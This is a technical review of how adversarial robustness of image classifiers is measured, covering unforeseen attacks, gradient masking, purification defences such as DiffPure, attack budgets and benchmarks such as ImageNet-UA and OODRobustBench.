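| L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| L∞, 8/255 | StAdv, 0.05 | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
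| L2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

A classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.30 under any attack, so a limit above that value doesn't guarantee a lower loss than uniform guessing. Only two of the twelve limits are below 2.30, both for the larger L2 budget, and in both cases the measured loss was higher than the limit. A valid bound can't be lower than the measured loss, so the calculation must have underestimated something. This was most likely the variation, because PGD may miss the pair of pictures whose features are farthest apart.

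Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be quite loose and may predict unforeseen loss poorly. The theory is more useful as a reason to try the penalty. VR lowered the measured loss under five of the six targets. The exception was the small L2 attack on the L∞-trained network. This attack added nothing to the training attack's loss without VR and almost nothing with it, but VR raised the training attack's loss from 0.93 to 1.26.

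The accuracy results support VR more directly. For an L2-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, VR raised union accuracy over the training attack and StAdv from 0.8% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. For an L∞-trained ResNet-18, union accuracy rose from 4.4% to 18.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten percentage points. Robustness to a larger L2 attack did not improve for this model.

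VR involved a smaller trade-off when Dai and colleagues combined it with perceptual adversarial training. With a training budget of 1, accuracy under LPA rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 71.6% to 72.5%. Union accuracy over L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv rose by only one point, to 28.8%, so most of the gain was against LPIPS-bounded attacks, which the classifier had been trained on.

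## When a high score comes from a weak attack

An attack can fail on a picture because the threat model contains no harmful version of it or because the search missed one. Gradient masking occurs when a classifier makes harmful pictures hard to find but does not remove them. The classifier's gradient may be zero, as in a network that rounds its inputs, or it may change randomly from run to run or point in an unhelpful direction.

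Very large outputs can also mask the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

If a classifier gives three labels the outputs 9, 6 and 3, and the first label is correct, the DLR loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5. Multiplying all three outputs by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. On 43 L∞-trained classifiers, a well-tuned PGD attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. Automatic step sizes lowered the DLR figure to 48.5%.

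Norm-bounded tests have AutoAttack to catch such failures, but there is no equivalent for StAdv, ReColorAdv, PPGD and LPA. OODRobustBench runs each of these attacks with one optimiser for a fixed number of steps. It averages the results of PPGD and LPA, which share a threat model, instead of counting an image as a failure when either attack succeeds.

### DINOv2 at the top of ImageNet-UA

DINOv2, which had the highest UA2, at first also seemed somewhat resistant to L∞ changes, although it had no adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues then attacked it with APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for DINOv2 ViT-large and for a ResNet-50 trained on L∞ changes of 8/255. "Both losses" means cross-entropy followed by a targeted form of DLR.

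| Dataset and budget | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, APGD, both losses | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, APGD, cross-entropy | DINOv2, APGD, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, 2/255 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 42.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, 4/255 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 39.7 | 17.3 | 0.0 |
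| ImageNet-100, 8/255 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 37.7 | 14.5 | 0.0 |

On ImageNet-100 at 8/255, PGD made DINOv2 look more than twice as robust as the adversarially trained network, although DINOv2 had no robustness. The PGD results alone were reason for suspicion, because on ImageNet, quadrupling the budget halved the ResNet-50's accuracy but lowered DINOv2's by only 2.3 points.

The 0.0% does not carry over directly to UA2, because none of the eight UA2 attacks searches over L∞ pixel changes. ConvNeXt-V2-large also has a fairly high UA2 without any L∞ robustness. But the UA2 attacks also rely on ordinary PGD, and the gradient has to pass through the classifier before it reaches the snowflakes or the wood rings. If PGD fails to find pixel changes that fool DINOv2, it may also fail to find snowflakes or wood rings that do.

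DINOv2's JPEG result is the most doubtful. Its accuracy is 14.3% under this attack, close to its 15.3% under PGD, while the other classifiers without adversarial training in the main results table have at most 0.2%. If DINOv2's true JPEG accuracy were zero, its UA2 would fall from 27.7 to 25.9, only 0.1 above the L∞-trained ViT-base. A better search might also lower the ViT's score, so it is unclear which is more robust.

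Two other experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that their attacks generally work. Accuracy was 74.1% under random search with 1,000 tries per picture and 7.2% under their gradient search. In their transfer tests on four networks, the direct attack always did more damage than the transferred one, whereas gradient masking often produces the opposite result. The four networks did not include DINOv2, however. The small variation in UA2 between random starts doesn't rule out a weak attack either, because a search can fail in the same way every time.

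### Three outliers in OODRobustBench

Hypersphere embedding (HE), max-margin adversarial training (MMA) and adaptive smoothing (AS) scored well above the trend under threat shift, with an effective robustness of 9 to 16 points. For HE and MMA, at least the robustness to the training attack is real. Croce and colleagues measured 53.7% for HE and 41.4% for MMA under AutoAttack, close to the 53.8% and 41.9% listed in OODRobustBench.

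MM5, the benchmark's substitute for AutoAttack, clearly overestimated the robustness of two classifiers, MMA and DyART. DyART has the third-highest threat-shift score of the 20 L∞-trained classifiers in Li and colleagues' published ranking. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the suspicion that some classifiers score well under threat shift because they are hard to attack properly.

Li and colleagues' averages also limit what the three methods can have scored under PPGD, StAdv and LPA, the attacks that defeat most L∞-trained classifiers. HE's threat-shift score of 46.2% is an average of six accuracies, so they add up to about 277. Its accuracy under the larger L∞ budget cannot exceed its 53.8% under the smaller one, and its accuracies under L2 and ReColorAdv should not exceed the 85.1% it reaches on unaltered pictures. These three accuracies add up to at most 224, so HE must have averaged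 at least about 18% under the other three attacks. If its accuracies under L∞, L2 and ReColorAdv were on the trend lines rather than at these upper limits, it must have averaged 38% under the other three.

| Classifier | Lowest possible mean under PPGD, StAdv and LPA | Mean if the other three attacks follow the trend | Mean the trend predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE | 18% | 38% | 5% |
| AS | 7% | 26% | 7% |
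| MMA | 0% | 25% | 4% |

All the figures in this table are inferred from published averages and trend lines. For comparison, AlexNet-bounded PAT, which trains on LPIPS changes, averaged 34% over the same three attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. HE may have matched it after training only on L∞ changes, which would be remarkable if the attacks worked properly.

HE's low confidence is one reason to doubt that they did. Croce and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points for L∞-robust classifiers but 70 points for HE. Since HE labels 85% of pictures correctly, its average confidence must be about 15%, barely above the 10% of a uniform guess among ten classes. Its outputs for the ten classes must therefore be close together.

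Small differences between the classifier's outputs can weaken an attack that balances the classifier's loss against a penalty. StAdv, for example, adds a penalty of 0.05 times the unevenness of the pixel displacements. If a warp improves the attacker's loss by 1 and adds 10 to the unevenness, the penalty rises by only 0.5, so the attack accepts the warp. If the classifier's outputs were ten times smaller, a loss proportional to them would improve by only 0.1, and the attack would reject the same warp even if it caused the same error.

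ReColorAdv and LPA also use penalties. If Li and colleagues ran them in this form, HE may have faced weaker versions than other classifiers did. This is also an inference, but it would be easy to test by multiplying HE's outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, and running the attacks again.

MMA has the opposite problem of too much confidence, which tends to shrink the cross-entropy gradient. The only other overconfident classifier in the L∞ comparison was an ordinary network. MMA's advantage also disappears when the training norm changes. An MMA network trained on L2 changes had a threat-shift score of 16.5%, the lowest of the 19 L2-trained classifiers that Li and colleagues list. Another classifier with almost the same robustness to the training attack scored 18.3%. This suggests that wide margins don't protect against unfamiliar attacks in general.

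AS combines a robust network with an ordinary one that has almost no robustness. A robust network with the same architecture as the robust half had 70.7% accuracy under the training attack and a threat-shift score of 35.8%, while AS had 69.5% and 46.7%. It is hard to see how the ordinary network could add 11 points to the threat-shift score. It may help under mild attacks, where its higher accuracy matters, or attacks may have more trouble finding images that fool the combination.

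### Purification before classification

Purification defences clean a picture before the classifier sees it. The best-known example, DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022), uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. DiffPure first adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. Since neither step depends on a particular attack, the method should in principle work against unforeseen ones.

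The same design makes DiffPure difficult to test. The attacker needs a gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a great deal of memory, and the random noise changes that gradient on every run. Evaluators use three techniques to deal with this:

- Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient.
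- Expectation over Transformations (EOT) averages the gradient over several random runs.
- Gradient checkpointing recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, so the exact gradient fits in memory.

The attack technique greatly affects measured robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffPure and its own purifier on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the fine-tuned, diffusion-based version of AMRM-Pure in the last column.

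| Attack | DiffPure | AMRM-Pure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 93.1 |
| Square Attack, by an attacker unaware of the purifier | 89.2 | 93.3 |
| BPDA with EOT | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| AutoAttack with full gradients | – | 75.8 |
| PGD with EOT and exact gradients | 42.2 | 62.1 |

DiffPure's accuracy falls from 78.5% to 42.2% when the attacker uses the exact gradient. The 42.2% was measured with a larger classifier, but that classifier is more accurate on unaltered pictures, so its size is unlikely to explain the drop. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy was 77.5% on unaltered pictures and 30.2% under the same kind of attack with a budget of 4/255.

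The choice of attack affects measured accuracy even when every test uses exact gradients and EOT. Under an L2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 78.4% accuracy against DeepFool, 74.8% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, 63.9% against AutoAttack and 60.8% against PGD. AutoAttack is therefore not the strongest test for this kind of defence. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this and, like other recent studies, mainly use 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step.

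The comparison between AMRM-Pure and adversarial training, however, uses AutoAttack again. On that test, AMRM-Pure scores 75.8%, compared with 63.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Under PGD with EOT, AMRM-Pure scores 62.1%, so its lead disappears. The adversarially trained classifiers did, though, use a million extra training images that AMRM-Pure did not.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because each test used 512 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about four points at this level of accuracy. Two of the paper's tables also give different scores, 75.5% and 69.6%, for what appears to be the same L2 test of the same defence. Larger samples would take a long time to test. The standard attack needs 4,000 gradients per picture, and DiffPure takes 12.4 seconds to process 32 CIFAR-10 pictures. At that speed, the forward passes needed to attack 512 pictures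 would take about nine days on one graphics card.

The exact gradient may not be enough to test AMRM-Pure either. Its purifier is a network that reconstructs hidden patches of a picture. Adversarial noise makes the reconstruction worse, so the defence adjusts the picture in small steps that reduce the reconstruction error. As the paper describes the method, each step uses only the sign of a gradient. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so exact differentiation does not show how the purifier's correction would change with the picture. An adapted attack could replace the sign with a smooth function when computing gradients. The paper's BPDA test also uses an approximation, but it did less damage than PGD with EOT, so it was probably not a strong version of this attack.

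Dou and colleagues also test what they call unseen threats, but these are only L1 changes of up to 12 and L2 changes of up to 1. Both attacks are technically unforeseen because AMRM-Pure's fine-tuning used L∞ changes. Both did less damage than the L∞ attack, leaving AMRM-Pure with an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 65.1% under L1 and 73.6% under L2.

Spatial or colour attacks would be a more demanding test. AMRM-Pure limits its correction to a small L∞ change, but moving a pixel's sampling point by a fraction of a pixel can change its value by dozens of levels. The purifier could not restore such an image, though it might still change it enough for the classifier to label it correctly. A smoothly warped photograph may also look so natural that the purifier removes little.

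### What a sound test requires

An evaluator should adapt the attack to the defence. Against a purifier, the evaluator should compute gradients through every step, average over the purifier's randomness and replace any function whose derivative is zero. If a classifier's outputs are very large or very small, the evaluator should rescale them or use a loss such as DLR. Croce and colleagues warn that averaging over random runs is often effective but may not be enough, which is one reason RobustBench excludes randomised defences.

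The evaluator should also use several search methods, including at least one that needs no gradient. RobustBench describes a defence whose reported accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack. Most of AutoAttack's gradient-based searches had lowered accuracy much less than its gradient-free Square Attack, so Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

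Evaluators could apply the same idea to StAdv's displacements or the settings of the ImageNet-UA attacks. They could also try pictures made against other classifiers, and keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling. Since these searches all cover the same threat model, a picture should count as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them.

Finally, accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows. With a large enough L∞ budget, an attacker can replace any picture with one from another class, so if a classifier stays accurate at that budget, the attack's search has failed. DINOv2's accuracy under PGD barely changed between budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, which was an early sign of this problem.

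The check is less strict for attacks that cannot turn every picture into every other. A colour attack, for example, might at most turn a photograph into a uniform grey square. But once people can no longer recognise the pictures, a classifier should still do little better than guessing. The Fog attack of 2019 seems to fail this check, because a classifier trained on Fog stayed fairly accurate even at the attack size where the pictures were apparently becoming unrecognisable. The network may have learned to recognise pictures through fog better than people can, or the attack may have stopped finding fog patterns that cause errors.

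## Where the line between the two families falls, and how budgets are matched

Even with a perfect search, an evaluator would have to decide which attacks to treat as alike and how strong to make each one. OODRobustBench groups its attacks by whether an Lp norm limits the pixel difference, and it took most of its budgets from earlier papers.

Other researchers drew the line elsewhere. In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues grouped the L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks as "narrow threat models", separate from PPGD and LPA. Laidlaw and Feizi separated additive attacks, which choose a change for each pixel, from functional attacks, which apply one function to every pixel. ReColorAdv therefore belongs with L∞ attacks in the 2021 grouping but not in the other two.

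### What each budget limits

Most attacks in the non-norm-bounded family do have a norm in their definition. It measures something other than pixels.

| Attack | What the budget limits | How it measures size | Resulting limit on pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, L∞ | Pixel differences | The norm itself | Direct |
| ImageNet-UA attacks | Settings of an effect, such as snowflake brightness | L2 or L∞ | Depends on the effect |
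| PPGD, LPA | Differences in network activations | L2 | None that follows from the definition |
| ReColorAdv | Movement of each colour in a colour space | Largest change per channel, as in L∞ | Yes, but a loose one |
| StAdv, with a displacement limit | Distance that pixels move | Largest displacement | Only the contrast between nearby pixels |

LPIPS is itself an L2 distance, but between network activations. If it compared the pixels directly, PPGD and LPA would be L2 attacks.

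Training a classifier on small pixel changes may also help it against an attack with a different kind of limit, if that limit also keeps pixel values close to the originals. ReColorAdv and StAdv differ sharply in how close they keep those values.

### ReColorAdv has a pixel bound

Laidlaw and Feizi also ran ReColorAdv directly on red, green and blue values, allowing no channel to change by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so every image this version makes is within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of the original, or about 25 levels out of 255. This makes it an L∞ attack with the extra rule that pixels of the same colour must change by the same amount.

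The standard version uses the CIELUV colour space, with a limit of 0.06 per rescaled channel. A fixed formula converts CIELUV to RGB, so limiting the change in CIELUV also limits the change in RGB. For example, a mid-grey pixel with every channel at 128 has a brightness L of about 54. Raising L by 6 takes each channel to about 143. If U and V also move by up to 12, as the scaling formula allows, one channel can rise by about 32 levels. With the limit of 3 that Laidlaw and Feizi state in their text, it can rise by about 20. The bound is looser for some colours, and a black pixel can gain about 50 levels of red under the scaling formula.

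These changes are several times larger than the 8 levels allowed in ordinary L∞ training, yet they usually reduce accuracy less. Laidlaw and Feizi's L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 84.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy was 30.6% under the L∞ attack, 50.6% under standard ReColorAdv and 74.9% under the RGB version.

The rule about equal colours probably explains much of this. Suppose a classifier adds up four grey pixels of the same shade with weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 8 can raise the pixels with positive weights by 8 and lower the others by 8, which changes the score by 32. A recolouring attacker must change all four by the same amount, so a shift of 30 levels changes the score by 30 − 30 + 30 − 30 = 0. Real photographs contain many shades, so the cancellation is only partial.

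Laidlaw and Feizi attribute the transfer between L∞ and ReColorAdv to the fact that both attacks change each pixel in place, while StAdv moves features between pixels. By that explanation, transfer should occur in both directions, but a classifier trained on ReColorAdv had 45.8% accuracy under ReColorAdv and only 5.7% under L∞. The equal-colour rule accounts for this better, since recolouring never exposes a classifier to the fine patterns of increases and decreases in pixel values that an L∞ attacker can add.

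In OODRobustBench, robustness to the L∞ training attack predicted robustness to ReColorAdv much better than it predicted robustness to StAdv, PPGD or LPA, which also fits ReColorAdv's pixel bound.

StAdv has no comparable bound. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel swaps black and white. Nearly every value changes by the full 255 levels, and the L2 distance for a CIFAR-10-sized image is about 55, over 30 times the largest L2 distance possible in L∞ training at 8/255. The smoothness penalty does not prevent this, because all pixels move by the same amount.

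### One norm can cover different attacks

Norm-bounded attacks also vary. An L1 budget limits the total change, but the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a cap on the change to any single value and tightened it in steps. They tested 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained classifier, and found the tightest cap for each that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success.

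That cap was never above 32/255. In 11 of the 18 cases it was 8/255 or lower, so the L1 attack kept nearly all its success while staying within the usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10. The attacker has to apply the cap during the search, because clipping the large changes afterwards lowered the attack's success rate by up to 88 percentage points more than applying the cap throughout.

An L1 attack that stays within the L∞ limit is a seen attack for an L∞-trained classifier, despite the different norm. However, Shirian and colleagues found that how much a cap weakened the attack varied more among adversarially trained classifiers, so the result doesn't establish that L1 tests of these classifiers merely repeat L∞ tests.

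### How well the two families predict accuracy

Li and colleagues fitted a trend line for each of their six attacks. For an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 50% seen robustness, the division into two families explains only about a quarter of the variance among the lines' predictions. Moving ReColorAdv into the norm-bounded family raises that share to about 83%, because its predicted accuracy is close to that under L2. Some improvement was inevitable because the regrouping was based on the same predictions, but ReColorAdv's pixel bound is an independent reason for the move.

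The new boundary doesn't hold for every kind of training. Among published L2-trained classifiers, robustness to the training attack predicted robustness to ReColorAdv and PPGD about as well as it predicted robustness to a larger L2 budget, so a boundary at either attack would have little predictive value for those classifiers.

Evaluators could instead sort attacks by mechanism, separating those that change pixels in place, move them, recolour them or lay a pattern over the picture. They can do this before running any tests, and it correctly separates StAdv from L∞. It works less well for PPGD and LPA, which can change each pixel freely, as an L2 attack does, but defeat most L∞-trained classifiers.

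Measured correlation is more direct, because it groups attacks whose scores rise and fall together. Kang and colleagues used it in 2019 to group Fog, Gabor and Snow, which look nothing alike. Li and colleagues' regressions don't group attacks this way, because they compare each attack only with the training attack. For example, StAdv and LPA could both be weakly related to L∞ robustness but unrelated to each other.

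Correlating the attacks would also require testing each one at several budgets. LPA at 0.5 defeats almost every L∞-trained classifier, but at a smaller budget it might group with other attacks. Some of the apparent difference between families may therefore be a difference in strength.

Choosing attacks with different mechanisms is a reasonable way to get a varied set, and correlation can then identify redundant ones. The division by pixel norm groups attacks by how they limit their changes, but it is a poor guide to how classifiers will respond.

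### When a new norm makes the test easier

Changing the norm does not necessarily make an attack harder. Let ε be the L∞ budget used in training, r the L2 budget used in testing, and n the number of pixel values. Two comparisons determine whether either set of allowed changes contains the other:

- The L2 set lies inside the L∞ set only if r ≤ ε, because an L2 attacker may spend the whole budget on one value.
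- The L∞ set lies inside the L2 set only if ε√n ≤ r, because an L∞ attacker may change every value by ε.

If the limits on valid pixel values are ignored, each set contains changes that the other excludes when r is between ε and ε√n. This range is wide for images. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, it runs from 0.031 to 1.74. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values and ε = 4/255, it runs from 0.016 to 6.09. OODRobustBench's L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1 are within these ranges.

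An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows a change of 8 levels in about 254 values, since (0.5 × 255 / 8)² ≈ 254. The attacker in L∞ training, limited to 8 levels per value, could already make all such changes. To make a change not covered in training, the L2 attacker must alter at least one value by more than 8 levels, and the number of values it can alter is inversely proportional to the square of the change. At 16 levels, the budget covers only about 64 values.

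Published accuracies confirm that the L2 attack is usually an easier test than the training attack. Li and colleagues' trend line predicts higher accuracy under L2 than under the training attack for any classifier with less than about 68% seen robustness, which includes all but two of the 20 L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in their published ranking. Their line for ReColorAdv predicts higher accuracy than under the training attack at every level of seen robustness. Two of the six unforeseen attacks are therefore typically milder than the training attack for these classifiers.

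L∞ training does not necessarily protect against every L2 budget below ε√n. The table compares the OODRobustBench trend with two classifiers from Laidlaw and colleagues' study.

| L∞ attack | Largest L2 size it can reach | L2 test budget | Accuracy under L∞ | Accuracy under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 50% | 61.5% (trend) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 1 | 49.0% | 19.2% |
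| ImageNet-100, 4/255 | 6.09 | 4.71 | 55.7% | 3.7% |

All three L2 budgets are below the largest L2 size that the L∞ attack can reach, but in two cases the L2 attack is far more damaging. This is because the attacker can concentrate the change where the classifier is most sensitive. On CIFAR-10, accuracy differs by roughly 42 points between budgets of 0.5 and 1, although the classifiers and the exact attacks also differ.

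OODRobustBench's ImageNet budget of 1 leaves little room for concentrated changes. It allows an attack to change about 254 of the 150,528 values by 16 levels, while the ImageNet-100 budget of 4.71 allows 5,625 such changes. A random change with an L2 size of 1 would rarely exceed the L∞ training limit, because its largest value would typically be about 3 levels and training allows 4. Attacks are not random, but these numbers fit the ImageNette result of Dai and colleagues, in which an L2 attack of size 1 fooled the classifier on no additional pictures.

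Testing an L2-trained classifier on L∞ attacks is much harsher than the reverse, so a label such as "different norm" covers tests of very different difficulty.

### Four ways to set a budget

The suites use different rules to set their budgets, so their L2 budgets differ widely. The table gives these budgets for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Suite | Main rule for setting budgets | L2 budgets |
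|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen Attack Robustness (2019) | Accuracy of classifiers trained on the attack | 0.59 to 18.8 on ImageNet-100 |
| Perceptual adversarial training study (2021) | Human perceptibility on ImageNet-100, earlier values on CIFAR-10 | 4.71 on ImageNet-100, 1 on CIFAR-10 |
| MultiRobustBench (2023) | Twenty evenly spaced strengths | 0.125 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10 |
| OODRobustBench (2023) | Earlier papers | 0.5 or 1, depending on dataset and training |

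**Copying budgets from earlier papers** takes little work and makes results comparable, but it also repeats old mistakes. The ReColorAdv budget of 0.06 comes from Laidlaw and Feizi, who wanted a tighter limit on hue and colourfulness than on brightness because people notice those changes more. Their scaling formula does the reverse, yet Laidlaw and colleagues reused 0.06 in 2021, and OODRobustBench then adopted it from them. The error may be one reason people noticed ReColorAdv so often at this budget.

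A copied budget may also no longer serve its original purpose. An L2 budget of 0.5 is standard for training on CIFAR-10, where it sets a moderately difficult task for L2-trained classifiers. When the same budget is used for an unforeseen attack on L∞-trained classifiers, the task is mostly easy.

Matching budgets by **human perceptibility** makes them comparable across attacks with different units, and it suits a defender who expects hidden alterations. However, equally visible attacks are not equally hard to resist. In the Mechanical Turk study, people noticed L∞, L2, JPEG and StAdv changes about equally often at medium budgets, but classifiers trained on those attacks misclassified 25.2% of images under JPEG, 34.7% under StAdv, 44.3% under L∞ and 59.0% under L2.

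Evaluators must also judge attack strength afresh for each new dataset, since a shift of one pixel matters more in a picture 32 pixels wide than in one 224 pixels wide. Effects such as Wood or Fog are plainly visible, so evaluators must ask whether people can still recognise the object, rather than whether two pictures look different. This test sets only an upper limit on strength.

Budgets can be matched by **the accuracy of classifiers trained on the attack**, which measures how much resistance is achievable. Kang and colleagues did this in 2019, and Laidlaw and colleagues' 2021 data provide an independent check on two of their matches. The table shows the 2021 results at the L2 and JPEG budgets that Kang and colleagues paired with an L∞ budget of 4, with PPGD added at a similar error rate.

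| Attack | Budget | Errors by a classifier trained on the attack | Pairs in which people saw a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 600 | 40.6% | 8% |
| L∞ | 4 | 44.3% | 11% |
| L∞-JPEG | 0.25 | 44.0% | 51% |
| PPGD | 0.25 | 47.9% | 7% |

The three budgets that Kang and colleagues matched again produced similar error rates in the later study, even though it used untargeted attacks. But people noticed the JPEG attack more than four times as often as the L∞ attack. No single set of budgets can equalise both visibility and difficulty, so the evaluator has to choose which one to match.

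Difficulty is the better basis for matching budgets when comparing a classifier's weaknesses. If a classifier does worse under attack A than under attack B, and specialists do equally well under both, the gap reflects the classifier and not the budgets. However, this method requires training specialists for every attack, and its results depend on how well that training works.

Testing at many budgets can reveal whether two classifiers swap ranks as an attack grows stronger, which a single budget would hide. Rankings can also change when images are damaged at random. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to handwritten digits in ten steps. The small networks that did best at the fourth step lost, on average, more than 10% of their accuracy at the fifth, where other networks were more accurate.

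### Minimum-norm attacks and the whole curve

The most developed version of the sweep is *Adversarial Frontiers* by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026). They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change found for picture x, robust accuracy at any budget ε is

ρ(ε) = share of pictures with d(x) > ε

Suppose the distances for five pictures are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, where 0 means that the classifier was already wrong. Robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0.1, 40% at ε = 0.5 and 20% at ε = 1. A single set of distances therefore gives robust accuracy at every ε.

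Because any one attack may miss a smaller change, Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each picture. The resulting curve is the attack frontier. They then score each attack by how close it comes to the frontier:

AOI = [ρ(0) × ε_min − area under the attack's curve] / [ρ(0) × ε_min − area under the frontier]

AOI stands for Attack Optimality Index, ρ(0) is accuracy on unaltered images, and ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε_min. If ρ(0) = 0.8, ε_min = 2, and the areas are 0.7 for the attack and 0.6 for the frontier, the AOI is (0.8 × 2 − 0.7) / (0.8 × 2 − 0.6) = 0.9.

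Running the entire pool on every classifier would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller ensembles. At each step, they gave more computation to the attack that added the most AOI per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the classifier. They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 classifiers not used to build them. For L2, an ensemble limited to 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at a single budget. For L1, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on eight classifiers with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

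The curves also show how much a ranking depends on the chosen budget. When Scionis and colleagues used budgets other than RobustBench's standard values, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet defences shifted by at least two under L∞.

The Defense Optimality Index avoids picking one ε by comparing classifiers over the whole range of budgets. It ranks each classifier by the gap between its robust accuracy curve and a defence frontier, which is the highest robust accuracy that any tested classifier achieves at each budget. The ranking still depends on which classifiers are in the comparison, because a strong new one can raise the frontier at some budgets and not at others.

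The work covers L0 (the number of changed values), L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, but not spatial, colour or perceptual ones. The basic idea extends to those easily. MultiRobustBench already searches for the lowest StAdv, Elastic or ReColorAdv strength that fools a classifier on each picture, though only among twenty fixed values.

A full curve for each attack still doesn't make the attacks comparable. In MultiRobustBench, StAdv's maximum of 0.1 and the L2 maximum of 2.5 are equivalent only in being the twentieth strength on their scales. Evaluators could solve this by plotting accuracy against the share of people who notice the change, or against the error rate of classifiers trained on the attack. The 2021 study provides both measures for its seven attacks on ImageNet-100.

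## Whether a plain mean over attacks is a sound summary

Once an evaluator has chosen the attacks and their budgets, each classifier has one robust accuracy per attack. ImageNet-UA and OODRobustBench reduce these to a plain mean, which is a special case of a weighted one:

score = p₁ × Acc(A₁) + … + p_k × Acc(A_k)

Here p_i is the share of attackers who use attack A_i, and the plain mean sets every share to 1/k. Dai and colleagues note that an expected error of this kind suits a defender who knows how often attackers use each attack. The test suites do not measure these frequencies. As a forecast of accuracy under attack, the plain mean therefore rests on three assumptions:

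- Every attack in the suite is equally common.
- Attackers do not choose an attack because it works well against this classifier.
- A point of accuracy is worth the same under every attack, so a rise from 0% to 10% under Kaleidoscope counts as much as one from 50% to 60% under JPEG.

### The case for the mean

The plain mean accuracy over attacks is easy to compute and explain, and it is the right summary for some attackers. Suppose people pick a tool because it is free or easy to run, use it for every attack, and never compare it with others. If the tools are equally common, the mean equals the share of attacked pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

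In the UA2 formula of Kaufmann and colleagues, the attacker chooses an attack at random and then optimises it fully against the classifier. The random choice fits poorly with that level of skill, because the code for the attacks Snow and Wood is public, and anyone able to run Snow could also run Wood.

The mean is also stable across repeated tests, as UA2 varied by only about 0.1 points between random starts. It is much less stable if the evaluator changes the attacks. DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained ViT-base by 1.9 points in UA2, but its lead ranges from 38 points under Kaleidoscope to −38 points under JPEG. If the eight attacks were a random sample of possible attacks, the standard error of the 1.9-point lead would be about 8 points.

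### Reweighting OODRobustBench

A plain mean over the attacks in OODRobustBench gives the non-norm-bounded family two-thirds of the weight only because four of the six attacks belong to it. Li and colleagues published each family's mean for 16 defences on CIFAR-10, and the order of two of them depends on this weighting. One is ordinary PGD training on L∞ changes. The other, MAAT-Max, trains on L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv, using whichever attack gives the highest loss at each step.

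| Training | Non-norm-bounded mean | Norm-bounded mean | Plain mean of six | Equal family weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 19.1 | 45.5 | 27.9 | 32.3 |
| MAAT-Max | 30.2 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

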